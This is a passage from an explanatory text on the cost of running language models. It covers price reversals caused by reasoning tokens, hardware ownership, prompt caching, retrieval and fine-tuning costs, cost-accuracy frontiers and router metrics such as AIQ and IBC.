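The reversal between the small and large models in the example is common in practice. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight leading reasoning models on 12 tasks, including competition mathematics, programming and agent work. In 32% of the 336 comparisons between two models on the same task, the model with the lower list price actually cost more to run, in one case 28 times as much. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 80% lower than GPT-5.4's, but running it on all the tasks cost 38% more.

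These figures come from the revised version of May 2026. The first version, from March, covered nine tasks and found reversals in 21.8% of 252 comparisons. In the revision, Chen and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among the factors that produced it, to estimate how much each factor contributed to the differences in cost. The main causes were the number of reasoning tokens and, in agent tasks, the number of turns. One model could use ten times as many reasoning tokens as another on the same query.

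A competition problem in the March version shows how this happens. GPT-5.2 used 461 tokens for reasoning and 562 for its visible answer, while Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749 and 586. Both solved the problem in much the same way. Output tokens cost $14 per million for GPT-5.2 and $3 per million for Gemini 3 Flash, so GPT-5.2's output cost about 1.4 cents and Gemini 3 Flash's about 3.7 cents.

To test whether reasoning caused the reversals, Chen and colleagues recalculated all the bills in the March version with reasoning tokens priced at zero. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well the order of list prices matched the order of actual costs. Tau is 1 minus twice the share of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite order, so it is 1 when the rankings agree completely and 0 when they disagree on half the pairs. Without the cost of reasoning, the average tau rose from 0.563 to 0.873 and the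 number of reversals fell from 6.1 to 1.8 of the 28 pairs on each task, so reasoning tokens explained most of the reversals.

The researchers defined list price as the input price plus the output price. This choice hardly affects the result, even though most of the cost was for output. Ranking the models in the March version by output price alone gives the same order, except for a tie between Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5.

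Differences in settings matter more. In the March version, Chen and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 with extended reasoning off and the other seven models with reasoning on. Haiku appears in 25 of the 55 reversals, including the largest, in which Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Haiku on MMLU-Pro. Without Haiku, 30 of the remaining 189 comparisons are reversals, or 16%. The reversals with Haiku are real, and knowing about them would save money for a customer choosing between these configurations. But they show that a model without reasoning can be cheaper than one with it, which is less surprising than large cost differences between models that all reason.

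Customers can avoid the problem by running a sample of their own queries and checking the bill. Moon (2026) did this for *The Price of Thinking* in July 2026, using 30 problems from that year's AIME, an American mathematics competition. At their default effort, GPT-5.6 Terra cost an average of 2.3 cents per call, Claude Sonnet 5 cost 7.0 cents and Claude Fable 5 cost 21.6 cents. Terra solved 28 of the 30 problems and Fable solved all 30. Sonnet, which had five attempts at each problem, was right 91% of the time. Moon included the cost of wrong and missing answers, since customers pay for those too, and checked the totals against the changes in the account balances.

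The sample has to contain enough queries to capture the expensive ones. Fable's median cost per problem was 10.5 cents, about half its average, and a single problem cost $1.99, almost a third of the total for all 30.

### Renting or owning the hardware

A company can also buy hardware and run an open-weight model itself. Its cost per token is then the cost of the machine per second divided by the number of tokens it generates per second. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, made this calculation for a server with eight NVIDIA B300 processors. They work for Lenovo, which sells servers and would benefit if more companies decided to own them. They estimated that the system would cost $1.013 million over five years, including power, cooling and maintenance, or about $0.38 a minute. They then measured its throughput with six models:

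| Model | Cloud price per million tokens | Cost on the server | Saving on the same workload |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | $3.60 | $0.142 | 25.6 times |
| Qwen3.6-27B | $3.60 | $0.181 | 20.0 times |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | $2.15 | $0.162 | 13.6 times |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | $0.30 | $0.067 | 4.5 times |
| Qwen3-32B | $0.52 | $0.196 | 2.8 times |
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.37 | $0.192 | 2.0 times |

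The savings depend heavily on cloud prices. Wani and colleagues measured Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.6-27B on the same server and found hardware costs within 10% of each other, but the cloud price was seven times as high for Qwen3.6-27B. Because both models ran on the same machine, this is better evidence than Du's comparison that prices can differ from costs.

The calculation also assumes a steady supply of work, and Wani and colleagues acknowledge that an underused server costs more per token. Owning this server costs about $550 a day, whether or not it is in use. At the cloud price, $550 buys about 150 million tokens from Qwen3.5-397B, which the server could generate in an hour. Owning would be cheaper for anyone who needs more than 150 million tokens a day. For Gemma 4 31B, $550 buys about 1.5 billion tokens, so the server would have to be in use for more than half of every day to be cheaper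 than the cloud.

Suppose the developer in the worked example sends a million queries a day. With a zero-shot prompt, the small model costs $200 a day in the cloud, so buying the server would not be worthwhile. With reasoning, the model costs $4,100 a day in the cloud, and using the server instead would cut that to about $550. The server would have to generate about 23,000 tokens per second if the queries arrived evenly, which should be possible, since it generated 33,000 per second with the much larger Gemma 4 31B.

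That is well below the $2,000 a day that the large model costs in the cloud with a zero-shot prompt, but the large model would also cost about $550 a day if the developer moved it to the server. The lower figure therefore doesn't mean that owning the server reverses the ranking of the two configurations. While the server has spare capacity, switching between them changes the electricity bill and the waiting time, but not the price of the machine.

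## What examples, documents and reasoning add to the cost

Anything a developer adds to a bare question has a marginal cost, which is the cost of the query with the addition minus the cost without it, on the same model. With per-token prices, the developer can calculate it by applying the billing formula to only the extra input and output tokens.

In the worked example, eight prompt examples add 1,600 input tokens per query, which cost $0.80 per 1,000 queries on the small model and $8 on the large one. Reasoning adds 1,950 output tokens per query, which cost $3.90 per 1,000 queries on the small model.

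Examples and documents can also change how much the model writes. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, Sypherd and colleagues asked a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to think step by step. It used an average of 169 input tokens and 347 output tokens per question. Adding four examples with short written reasoning raised the input to 965 tokens but cut the output to 163. The total number of tokens more than doubled, but the bill would rise by only 4% if output tokens were priced at four times input tokens, as in the worked example. At five times, it would fall by 6.5%.

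Reasoning and freshly retrieved documents add to the cost of each query. Caching can spread the cost of processing the same examples over many queries. Developers pay only once to search for a good prompt, fine-tune a model or build an index of documents. If this one-off cost is F and each query then costs c, the average cost over N queries is c + F/N.

### How token use grows

Sypherd and colleagues sort prompting methods by how quickly their token use grows when a developer raises a setting, such as the number of examples. They call the scheme Big-O-tok, after the Big-O notation that computer scientists use to describe how running time grows. The notation keeps only the fastest-growing term and drops constants.

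The unit is the shortest text that states a question and its answer. In the table, k is the number of examples, p is the number of reasoning chains sampled for self-consistency, a is the text that reasoning adds, and w is any text besides the answer that the model writes when given only a question.

| Method | Tokens, in units | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 1 + w | constant |
| "Let's think step by step" | 1 + a | constant |
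| Examples | 1 + k | k |
| Examples with reasoning | (1 + a)(1 + k) | k |
| Self-consistency | p(1 + a)(1 + k) | p × k |

Tests of the scheme covered three models and three benchmarks. Prompts contained three examples for BBH (a set of hard reasoning tasks), eight for GSM8K and four for MMLU. Self-consistency with ten chains should then use 30, 80 and 40 times as many tokens as a bare question, an average of 50. The observed average was 29.3.

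Most of the gap comes from GSM8K. By the paper's token counts, the ratio averaged about 30 on BBH and 31 on MMLU, fairly close to the predictions, but only 27 on GSM8K. The prediction assumes that each example is as long as a whole bare exchange. On GSM8K, a bare exchange took 280 to 300 tokens, because recent models explain their answers without being asked, while an example with its worked solution took only about 65. Eight examples therefore added less text than two bare exchanges. On BBH the examples were much longer, about 230 tokens each. Counting the question as well as the examples, which Big-O notation leaves out, would make the prediction worse, at 60.

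The scheme is much more accurate within a single method. Doubling the number of chains from five to ten doubled the tokens, and ten chains used 9.9 times as many as one. Big-O-tok can therefore tell a developer what will happen to token use if a setting changes, but it's a poor way to estimate how much more one method costs than another. It also counts input and output tokens equally, as Sypherd and colleagues acknowledge. (Their other proposal, a ratio of tokens to accuracy called Token Cost, comes up in a later section.)

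Adding more examples can lengthen a prompt without improving accuracy much. On GSM8K, three examples with reasoning raised the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 81.2% to 88.8% and added 137 tokens per query. Five further examples added another 333 tokens per query but raised accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

### Optimized examples against plain reasoning

Aali and colleagues compared the cost of the prompts whose effect on model rankings the first section described. Two of their methods use software to search for a good prompt. One tries random sets of up to three solved examples and keeps the best, and the other, MIPROv2, also rewrites the instructions. Both ask the model to reason before it answers. The table gives the average accuracy over six models and seven benchmarks, and the tokens that each prompt adds to HELM's standard one:

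| Prompt | Added prompt tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| HELM standard | 0 | 60.5% |
| Structured, no reasoning | 138 | 61.4% |
| Structured, with reasoning | 164 | 66.2% |
| Random search for examples | 1,741 | about 66.3% |
| MIPROv2 | 1,816 | about 66.3% |

Telling models to reason gave nearly as much gain as MIPROv2's prompt search, with less than a tenth of the added input. Small models may benefit more from the search. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, Qwen3 4B scored 75.3% with reasoning alone and 78.8% with MIPROv2.

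The token figures cover only the prompt. Aali and colleagues capped outputs at under 200 tokens and concluded that nearly all the difference in cost came from the input. Counting only prompt tokens is a fair way to compare reasoning with and without examples, since both prompts lead the model to write out its steps. But it understates the cost of reasoning compared with answering directly. If reasoning lengthened an answer from 10 tokens to 190, the extra output would cost as much as 720 input tokens at the worked example's prices, several times the 164 in the table.

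The capped results also provide little evidence about models that reason at length. The small model's 1,950 extra output tokens cost as much as 7,800 input tokens, more than four times the number in the longest optimized prompt. Without the cap, reasoning could have been more accurate and the most expensive option in the study.

### Prompt caching

Examples are the same in every query, so a provider can process them once and store the resulting key-value cache for the beginning of the prompt. If a later prompt begins with exactly the same tokens, the model reuses the cache and processes only the rest. According to *Silent and Costly* (2026), caching can cut the price of the repeated input to roughly a tenth and reduce the delay by up to 80%.

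With caching, the 1,600 tokens of examples are billed at a tenth of the input price, so they cost $0.08 per 1,000 queries on the small model instead of $0.80. The question and the answer still cost $0.10 each, so the total falls from $1.00 to $0.28. On the large model, the total falls from $10.00 to $2.80. The small model with reasoning still costs $4.10, because its prompt has hardly any repeated text and caching doesn't discount output. The large model with eight examples therefore costs about a third less than the small model with reasoning, whereas without caching it costs more than twice as much.

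Some recent models have larger discounts. OpenAI charges a twentieth of the input price for cached tokens on GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists a fortieth for Claude Fable 5.2. When OpenAI introduced caching in 2024, it charged half the input price for cached tokens.

The $0.28 figure leaves out the cost of storing the examples in the first place. On OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and later models, writing tokens to the cache costs 1.25 times the input price and keeps them for at least 30 minutes, a period that each use renews. Ten queries that share a stored text pay 1.25 + 9 × 0.1 = 2.15 times the price of processing it once, instead of 10 times. In general, if a share h of queries find the examples in the cache, the average price is

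0.1h + 1.25(1 − h)

times the normal one. Caching saves money when h is above about 22%. A developer who sends one query every few hours would probably pay to store the examples every time and get nothing back.

A badly placed cache marker has the same effect. By default, recent OpenAI models store the prompt up to the end of the latest message, which includes the user's question. Since the next question is different, the stored text doesn't match, and the customer pays the higher price for writing to the cache on every query. On the small model, the eight-example prompt would then cost about $1.23 per 1,000 queries, more than without caching. OpenAI and Anthropic advise developers to mark the end of the fixed text explicitly when the rest of the prompt changes.

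Providers also set a minimum prompt length for caching. It is 1,024 tokens for recent OpenAI models and between 512 and 4,096 for Anthropic's. Google sets it at 4,096 for its recent Gemini models, so the eight-example prompt wouldn't qualify for caching there. The minimum can make a longer prompt cheaper than a shorter one. In the worked example, three examples take 600 tokens, which is too few for OpenAI's cache, so the customer pays full price for them every time. Six examples take 1,200 tokens, which cost as much as 120 uncached tokens once they are in the cache.

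OpenAI gives a formula for this case. Let M be the minimum length, r and w the prices of reading and writing relative to normal input, and N the number of queries. Lengthening a shorter prompt to the minimum saves money if its fixed part is longer than

M × (r + (w − r)/N)

With M = 1,024, r = 0.1 and w = 1.25, the threshold is about 220 tokens for ten queries and approaches 102 tokens as the number of queries grows. The formula assumes that the text is in the cache for every query after the first, and it does not account for any effect on accuracy.

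Caching also weakens the "examples times chains" pattern in Big-O-tok, because all the chains share one prompt. On GSM8K, ten chains from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model used 6,550 input and 1,499 output tokens per question. At the small model's prices, that would cost $6.27 per 1,000 questions. If the first chain stored the prompt and the other nine reused it, the cost would fall to about $3.70. The prompt is long enough to cache only with a provider whose minimum is 512 tokens. The developer would also have to wait for the first response to begin before sending the other requests, because Anthropic doesn't make the stored text available until then.

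### Retrieved documents

Retrieved text is harder to cache because it changes with the question. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems*, measured what this means for a content-moderation service that processes about 12 billion tokens a day. The model has to place each message in a three-level scheme with 94 categories at its lowest level, and an answer counts as correct only if every level is right. The researchers had extracted more than 105,000 short pieces of guidance from past cases. For each message, a search system picked the most relevant ones and put them into the prompt of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. They varied the number of items on 1,500 test messages:

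| Retrieved items | Accuracy | Time per query |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 46.7% | 0.29 s |
| 1 | 65.8% | 0.44 s |
| 3 | 72.1% | 0.48 s |
| 5 | 76.4% | 0.50 s |
| 10 | 82.1% | 0.58 s |
| 20 | 81.3% | 0.70 s |
| 30 | 79.2% | 0.81 s |

A single item raised accuracy by 19 points. Going from ten items to thirty doubled the prompt from 3,310 tokens to 6,660 and lowered accuracy. The drop at thirty is probably real (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 5.0 points), but the difference between ten and twenty could be due to chance. Accuracy with randomly chosen items was only 57.0%, so most of the benefit came from finding relevant ones.

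The gain from retrieval outweighed differences between models. Without retrieved items, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.6%, well below the much smaller Qwen model with ten. Claude reached 90.4% when it was also given ten items. A drawback for the service's users was that retrieval raised the share of harmless messages the Qwen model flagged from 6.4% to 7.1%.

Sun and Zhang also tried giving every message the same guidance, which the system can cache. One version was a summary of frequently used items, and another contained fifty items in full. They timed each with caching off and on:

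| Guidance | Prompt tokens | Share from cache | Time, caching off | Time, caching on | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed summary | 4,520 | 99.7% | 4.90 s | 0.30 s | 69.4% |
| Fifty fixed items | 18,150 | 99.9% | 18.91 s | 0.41 s | 63.1% |
| Ten retrieved items | 3,310 | 39.9% | 1.49 s | 0.58 s | 82.1% |

Retrieval was the fastest of the three without caching and the slowest with it. Caching can reuse only the part of the prompt before the retrieved items, mainly the instructions and the list of categories, because the rest changes from one message to the next. It also doesn't shorten the search. The uncached times differ by more than the prompt lengths would suggest, perhaps because the 20 simultaneous requests had to share the processors.

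The effect on a bill could be just as large. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the summary would cost as much as about 460 ordinary tokens, the fifty fixed items 1,830 and the ten retrieved items 2,120. The fixed prompt would be cheaper than the retrieved one, even though it is more than five times as long. It would also be much less accurate, so the saving is no reason to choose it, but ranking the prompts by token count would give the wrong order of cost.

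The benefit of one addition depends on what else the developer has added. Sun and Zhang ran the same model with reasoning turned on, and the table prices their token counts at the small model's rates, without caching and without the cost of the search:

| Configuration | Cost per 1,000 queries | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neither | $0.69 | 46.7% |
| Reasoning | $1.43 | 58.1% |
| Ten retrieved items | $1.72 | 82.1% |
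| Both | $2.61 | 85.6% |

Reasoning raised accuracy by 11.4 points when added to the bare prompt, but by only 3.5 points when the prompt already contained retrieved items, where it also cost slightly more. A developer who measured reasoning only on the bare prompt would overestimate how much it helps when combined with retrieval.

Documents can even reduce the total cost if they shorten the model's answers enough. On GPQA-diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, retrieval lengthened the prompt from 270 tokens to 1,850 but shortened the answers from 2,440 tokens to 1,420. If output tokens cost four times as much as input tokens, the total cost would fall by a quarter. Adding random items made the answers slightly longer, so the longer prompt alone does not explain the shorter answers. The effect on accuracy is uncertain because the observed gain of 2.8 points is well within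 the margin of error.

*Retrieval-of-Thought* (Ahmed, Khan and colleagues, 2025) presents a system designed around this effect. It retrieves steps from earlier solutions to mathematics problems and assembles them into an outline for the model to follow. The paper reports up to 40% fewer output tokens and a 59% lower cost at the same accuracy. At fixed token prices, these figures can't both come from the same bill, because cutting output by 40% while lengthening the prompt would save less than 40%. The researchers also labelled the topic of each test problem by hand, which a real service would need to pay for or automate.

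Choosing documents can take more computation than reading them. In another test on GPQA-diamond, Sun and Zhang had a language model, rather than a search system, select the items. Accuracy rose to 78.0%, but the selection used about 55,000 tokens per question and took 59 of the 77 seconds needed for each answer. An evaluator who counted only the final prompt and the answer would miss most of the computation.

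### Costs paid once

One-off costs matter little for a busy service. Aali and colleagues spent less than $10 on their most expensive prompt search. The random search added 1,741 tokens of examples to each query, which would cost another $10 after about 11,500 queries at the small model's uncached price. Sun and Zhang extracted their guidance from around 300,000 labelled cases. Even if this had taken 10,000 tokens per case, the total would equal only six hours of the moderation service's traffic.

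Fine-tuning replaces the recurring cost of including examples in the prompt with a one-off training cost. The developer trains the model's weights further on solved examples and can then leave the examples out of the prompt. Liu, Tam and colleagues argued for this in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022), before the large providers offered caching discounts. They trained a small number of added weights in an 11-billion-parameter model. On a set of language tasks, the tuned model was more accurate than GPT-3 with examples in the prompt and needed about a thousandth of the FLOPs per query. But GPT-3 had 16 times as many parameters, so part of the saving came from using a smaller model.

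Suppose that a $40 fine-tune would let the small model reach 70% without examples. The number of queries needed to recover the money is:

break-even queries = one-off cost ÷ saving per query

Without caching, leaving out the examples saves $0.80 per 1,000 queries, so the fine-tune pays for itself after 50,000 queries. With caching, leaving them out saves only $0.08 per 1,000, so the fine-tune takes 500,000 queries to pay for itself. A developer who sends a million queries a day would recover the cost in 72 minutes without caching or 12 hours with it, and the difference hardly matters. At 1,000 queries a day, it would take 50 days or 500, and the developer may well have switched to a newer model before then.

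The calculation assumes that the tuned model costs the same per token as the original. In OpenAI's 2024 price list, fine-tuned GPT-4o mini cost twice as much as the standard version. If the small model's price also doubled, 1,000 zero-shot queries to the tuned version would cost $0.40. That is still less than the $1.00 for queries with uncached examples, but the break-even point would rise to about 67,000 queries. It is more than the $0.28 for queries with cached examples, so fine-tuning would never recover its cost in that case.

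Customers may soon lose the option of fine-tuning some closed models. In May 2026, OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to new users and said it would serve existing tuned models only until it retires their base models. A developer who runs an open-weight model on rented or owned hardware can still fine-tune it, and doesn't pay a provider's higher price per token for using the tuned model.

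## Dominance and the cost-accuracy frontier

In the worked example, nobody who cares only about money and accuracy would choose the small model with reasoning, because the large model with a bare question costs half as much and is slightly more accurate.

One configuration dominates another if it is at least as cheap and at least as accurate, and better on at least one of the two. The configurations that no other configuration dominates make up the frontier, which most papers call the Pareto frontier. Dominated configurations can be discarded without knowing what a correct answer is worth, but choosing among those on the frontier requires that value, which a later section discusses.

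### What dominance assumes

The argument assumes that higher accuracy is better, that lower cost is better, and that nothing else matters. Few people would dispute the first two assumptions, but the third is often false.

Latency is one reason to choose a dominated system. In *Pay for Hints, Not Answers*, Dong, Sharma and colleagues (2026) pair a Llama model of 3 billion parameters with one of 70 billion. For some questions, the large model writes only the beginning of an answer, as a hint, and the small model finishes it. In the "proactive" version, a classifier reads the question and decides whether to ask for a hint. In the "reactive" version, the small model first answers the question two or three times, and the system considers a hint only if too few of the answers agree. On 776 GSM8K problems, each version cost 3.6 cents in total, but the reactive version scored 89.1% and the proactive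 version 80.9%, so the reactive version dominates. On another set of mathematics problems, however, the reactive version took about 1.2 seconds to decide, compared with 7 milliseconds for the proactive version. A developer who needs fast responses, for a voice assistant for example, might reasonably choose the proactive version.

Accuracy doesn't measure reliability. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a customer-service benchmark on which performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed in all of eight runs. A configuration that solves the same 60% of questions every time has the same accuracy as one that has a 60% chance on each question, but the second would answer correctly eight times in a row on fewer than 2% of questions. Accuracy also doesn't measure how much harm errors do. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor,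 Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) points out that web benchmarks give a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card details.

A developer can add latency or reliability as a third criterion and require a dominating configuration to be at least as good on all three. But with each added criterion, fewer configurations are dominated, and the frontier soon includes nearly all of them. It is often more practical to set a limit first, such as two seconds per answer, and draw the frontier from the configurations that meet it.

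### Three frontiers from five configurations

The frontier also depends on how the developer measures cost:

| Configuration | Accuracy | Tokens per query | Dollars per 1,000 queries | FLOPs per query (trillions) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small, zero-shot | 60% | 250 | **0.20** | **4** |
| Small, eight examples | 70% | 1,850 | **1.00** | **30** |
| Small, with reasoning | 78% | 2,200 | 4.10 | **35** |
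| Large, zero-shot | 80% | **250** | **2.00** | **40** |
| Large, eight examples | 84% | **1,850** | **10.00** | **296** |

Bold figures mark the configurations on each frontier. The token frontier contains only the two large-model configurations, because the large model's zero-shot configuration uses no more tokens than any other and is more accurate than all three small-model configurations. The dollar frontier contains every configuration except the small model with reasoning. The FLOP frontier contains all five, because each gain in accuracy requires more operations.

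A developer who counted tokens would therefore discard the small model altogether, even though it has the lowest bill in dollars. Calling a model "on the frontier" means little without the unit of cost, and a frontier in dollars also needs the date of the prices. If the large model's prices slightly more than doubled, the small model with reasoning would be back on the frontier.

In published results too, whether a model is on the frontier can depend on whether cost is measured in tokens or dollars. Kapoor and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.1 on eight agent benchmarks. It was on the frontier for tokens and accuracy on three of them, but for dollars and accuracy on only one, because it cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, when GPT-5 cost $1.25 and $10. They also note that the price of OpenAI's o3 had fallen by 80% since its release.

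The choice of cost unit can make a product look cheaper than it is. *AI Agents That Matter* criticises a chart in which the developer Mistral measured cost by active parameters. The chart put Mixtral 8x7B at about the same cost as Llama 2 13B, although one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral. The paper recommends publishing input and output token counts along with the monetary cost, so that readers can redraw the plot at current prices.

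### Mixing two configurations

A developer doesn't have to send every query to the same configuration. Suppose a random share t of queries goes to configuration A and the rest to B. The average cost and the expected accuracy are then

cost = t × cost of A + (1 − t) × cost of B

accuracy = t × accuracy of A + (1 − t) × accuracy of B

As t rises from 0 to 1, the result moves along the straight line between the two configurations on the plot. A configuration below such a line is worse than some mixture, even if no single configuration dominates it.

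In FLOPs, this happens to the small model with eight examples, which uses 29.6 trillion operations per query and scores 70%. Sending 82% of queries to the small model with reasoning and 18% to the small model without it would use the same number of operations on average, but the expected accuracy would be 74.8%. In dollars, this does not happen to the eight-example prompt, but the margin is small. A mixture of the small and large zero-shot configurations that costs $1.00 per 1,000 queries would score 68.9%, about a point less.

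*RouterBench* (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024) uses random mixing as a baseline for routers, which are programs that choose a model for each query. It calls the best random mixture the "Zero router", and a router is useful only if it beats that mixture. A good router does so by sending the large model the queries that the small one would get wrong. Suppose the large model could answer every query that the small one can. A perfect router would then send it only the 40% of queries that the small zero-shot configuration gets wrong, and would reach 80% accuracy for $0.92 per 1,000 queries. Random mixing at that price reaches 68%.

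Kapoor and colleagues also allow mixing with a system that gives no answers, which has zero cost and zero accuracy. This removes from the frontier any configuration that costs half as much as another but is less than half as accurate. On a four-option multiple-choice exam, zero accuracy is too low a starting point, because random guessing is free and scores 25% on average.

Mixing guarantees only an average, which isn't always enough. In a medical service, two patients with the same question could get answers of different quality by chance. A mixture can also meet a limit on average but exceed it on individual queries. If a quarter of answers take 8 seconds and the rest take 0.2, the average is about 2 seconds, but a quarter of the answers miss a 3-second deadline. The straight line is also accurate only if a configuration costs the same per query when it receives fewer queries. On a company's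 own hardware, two models need more memory than one and run in smaller batches. With a cloud provider, a prompt that is used less often may drop out of the cache. In such cases, the plain frontier is the right one, including the configurations that a mixture would beat.

### Simple baselines against complex agents

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor et al., 2024) did much to make cost-accuracy plots prominent in agent evaluation. Kapoor et al. tested systems on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and ran each system five times. Three were elaborate. LDB debugs programs that fail a test, Reflexion has the model write down why its attempt failed before it tries again, and LATS also explores alternative solutions.

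The researchers compared them with three much simpler strategies. "Retry" calls GPT-4 up to five times until its program passes the example tests in the problem description. "Warming" does the same but gradually raises the temperature. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure. The table gives the average accuracy and the average cost of all 164 problems:

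| System | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5, one call | 73.9% | $0.05 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| GPT-4, one call | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Warming, GPT-4 | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry, GPT-4 | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Reflexion, GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB, GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS, GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Warming dominates Reflexion and LATS, and LATS cost 55 times as much as warming. LDB cost 2.6 times as much as warming and scored 0.1 points higher, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs of either system. LDB is still on the frontier because dominance counts any difference in accuracy, however small. Warming also dominated LATS with older versions of the models, where LATS cost 93 times as much and scored 83.5%, compared with 90.6% for warming.

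No individual system in the table dominates a single call to GPT-4, which costs $1.93, but a mixture of two systems does. Sending 76% of problems to warming and 24% to escalation would cost the same and have a higher expected accuracy, 91.2%, so the researchers left the single call off their frontier.

Retrying works on HumanEval because the software can stop once an answer passes the example tests. Questions about history have no such tests. In an earlier post, *AI leaderboards are no longer useful*, Kapoor, Stroebl and Narayanan say that extra computation can keep helping mainly where answers are easy to verify. They also warn that HumanEval is small and easy, and that models may have seen its problems in training, which would inflate the simple baselines' scores. Debugging and reflection may still help on harder programming tasks, but the elaborate systems' high scores were not evidence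 for those techniques, since repeated calls did about as well at lower cost.

A second experiment in *AI Agents That Matter* used software that searches for good prompts. The prompts were for finding all the documents needed to answer questions from HotPotQA, a benchmark whose questions draw on several sources. The software normally put up to eight worked examples in each prompt. When the researchers also set it to minimise cost, the running cost fell by 53% for GPT-3.5 and 41% for Llama 3 70B, at similar accuracy.

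The optimized GPT-3.5 prompt is not on the frontier when both models are plotted together. Optimizing the prompt saved money, but switching to Llama 3 would have saved more. Llama 3 with only formatting instructions succeeded on 52.7% of questions at a running cost of $0.111, while the optimized GPT-3.5 prompt succeeded on 50.9% for $0.174.

### Cost on leaderboards

The same group later built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which plots accuracy against both dollars and tokens. For the 2025 paper, Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on a benchmark's dollar frontier, and the most expensive run was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest models, was on the frontier for seven.

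Higher spending often did not improve accuracy. On a web-browsing benchmark, one system cost $171 and another cost $1,577. Their accuracies differed by two percentage points, and Hugging Face notes that the cheaper system scored higher. In 21 of 36 comparisons between reasoning settings, the higher setting was no more accurate than the lower one. If the higher setting also cost more, as it normally would, the lower setting dominated it.

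The OpenHands Index, a leaderboard described in *EarlyEval* (2026), also lists the measured dollar cost of running recent models on five software-engineering benchmarks. But in April 2026 Hugging Face wrote that most leaderboards still did not plot frontiers, and that HAL had paused evaluations of new models to work on reliability. Developers choosing between the newest models may therefore have to plot the frontier themselves.

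### The area under the frontier

A frontier is hard to put in a results table, so researchers often reduce it to one number. (The frontier cost-of-pass, one such number, belongs with the cost per correct answer in a later section.) The most common is the area under the curve. Hu and colleagues define it for routers as the Average Improvement in Quality, or AIQ. They draw the frontier R(c), including mixtures, and average its height over a range of costs:

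AIQ = 1/(c_max − c_min) × ∫ R(c) dc, from c_min to c_max

Despite its name, this is an average accuracy, not an improvement. Its advantage is that nobody has to choose an operating point. *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems* (2026) found that comparisons at a single point can be fragile. When routers sent 20% to 40% of queries to the large model, a slight change in that share could reverse their ranking.

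The evaluator still has to choose a range of costs, and this choice can determine which system wins. In the worked example, the three small configurations can count as one system and the two large ones as another. If a system's cheapest configuration is above the bottom of the range, Hu and colleagues extend its curve by mixing that configuration with a system that costs nothing and scores zero. If its most expensive configuration is below the top, they continue the curve at the same accuracy.

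| Range, dollars per 1,000 queries | Small model | Large model |
|---|---:|---:|
| $0.20 to $10 | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| $0.20 to $20 | 76.8% | 79.6% |

The models are the same in both rows. The rule for extending the curve matters just as much. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026) starts every curve from the lowest cost and quality in the comparison instead of from zero. If the large model's curve began at $0.20 and 60% and rose in a straight line to its first measured point, its score over the shorter range would be 79.8%, and it would rank first there too.

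An average over dollars also weights every budget in the range equally. In the range up to $10, the part above $2 makes up 82% of the total, although the overall frontier rises by only four points there. *LLM Router* (2026) uses a scaled inverse of cost as its axis, which weights the same budgets differently. Measures called AIQ can also be calculated differently. Dong and colleagues use the name for a curve without mixtures, which shows the best accuracy available within each budget.

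*Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation* objects that the area depends on the strength of the large model as well as the skill of the router. A router that picks at random between the small and large zero-shot configurations has an AIQ of 70% between $0.20 and $2.00. If the large model's accuracy were 90% instead of 80%, the same random router would score 75%. To address this, *LLM Router* also reports the router's area minus the area that the models reach as fixed choices.

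This kind of baseline matters because many routers add little. *LLMRouterBench* (2026), which covers 33 models and 21 datasets, found that most routing methods performed about the same and that several, including commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

### Slopes between a small and a large model

Other summaries describe a single point instead of the whole curve. Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *AutoMix*, built a system in which a small model answers a question, checks its own answer several times against the accompanying text, and passes doubtful cases to a large model. To measure whether this was worth the money, they defined the incremental benefit per cost, or IBC:

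IBC = (accuracy − small model's accuracy) ÷ (cost − small model's cost)

On the plot, this is the slope of the line from the small model to the system under test. If it is steeper than the slope from the small model to the large one, the system lies above the mixing line, so it does better than sending a random share of queries to the large model.

Accuracy-per-Cost Efficiency, or ACE, which Dong and colleagues use, is the first slope divided by the second. As they acknowledge, it ranks systems exactly as IBC does. The table applies both to the worked example, with the two zero-shot configurations as the small and large models:

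| Configuration | Points gained | Extra cost per 1,000 queries | IBC (points per dollar) | ACE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small, eight examples | 10 | $0.80 | 12.5 | 1.13 |
| Small, with reasoning | 18 | $3.90 | 4.6 | 0.42 |
| Large, zero-shot | 20 | $1.80 | 11.1 | 1.00 |
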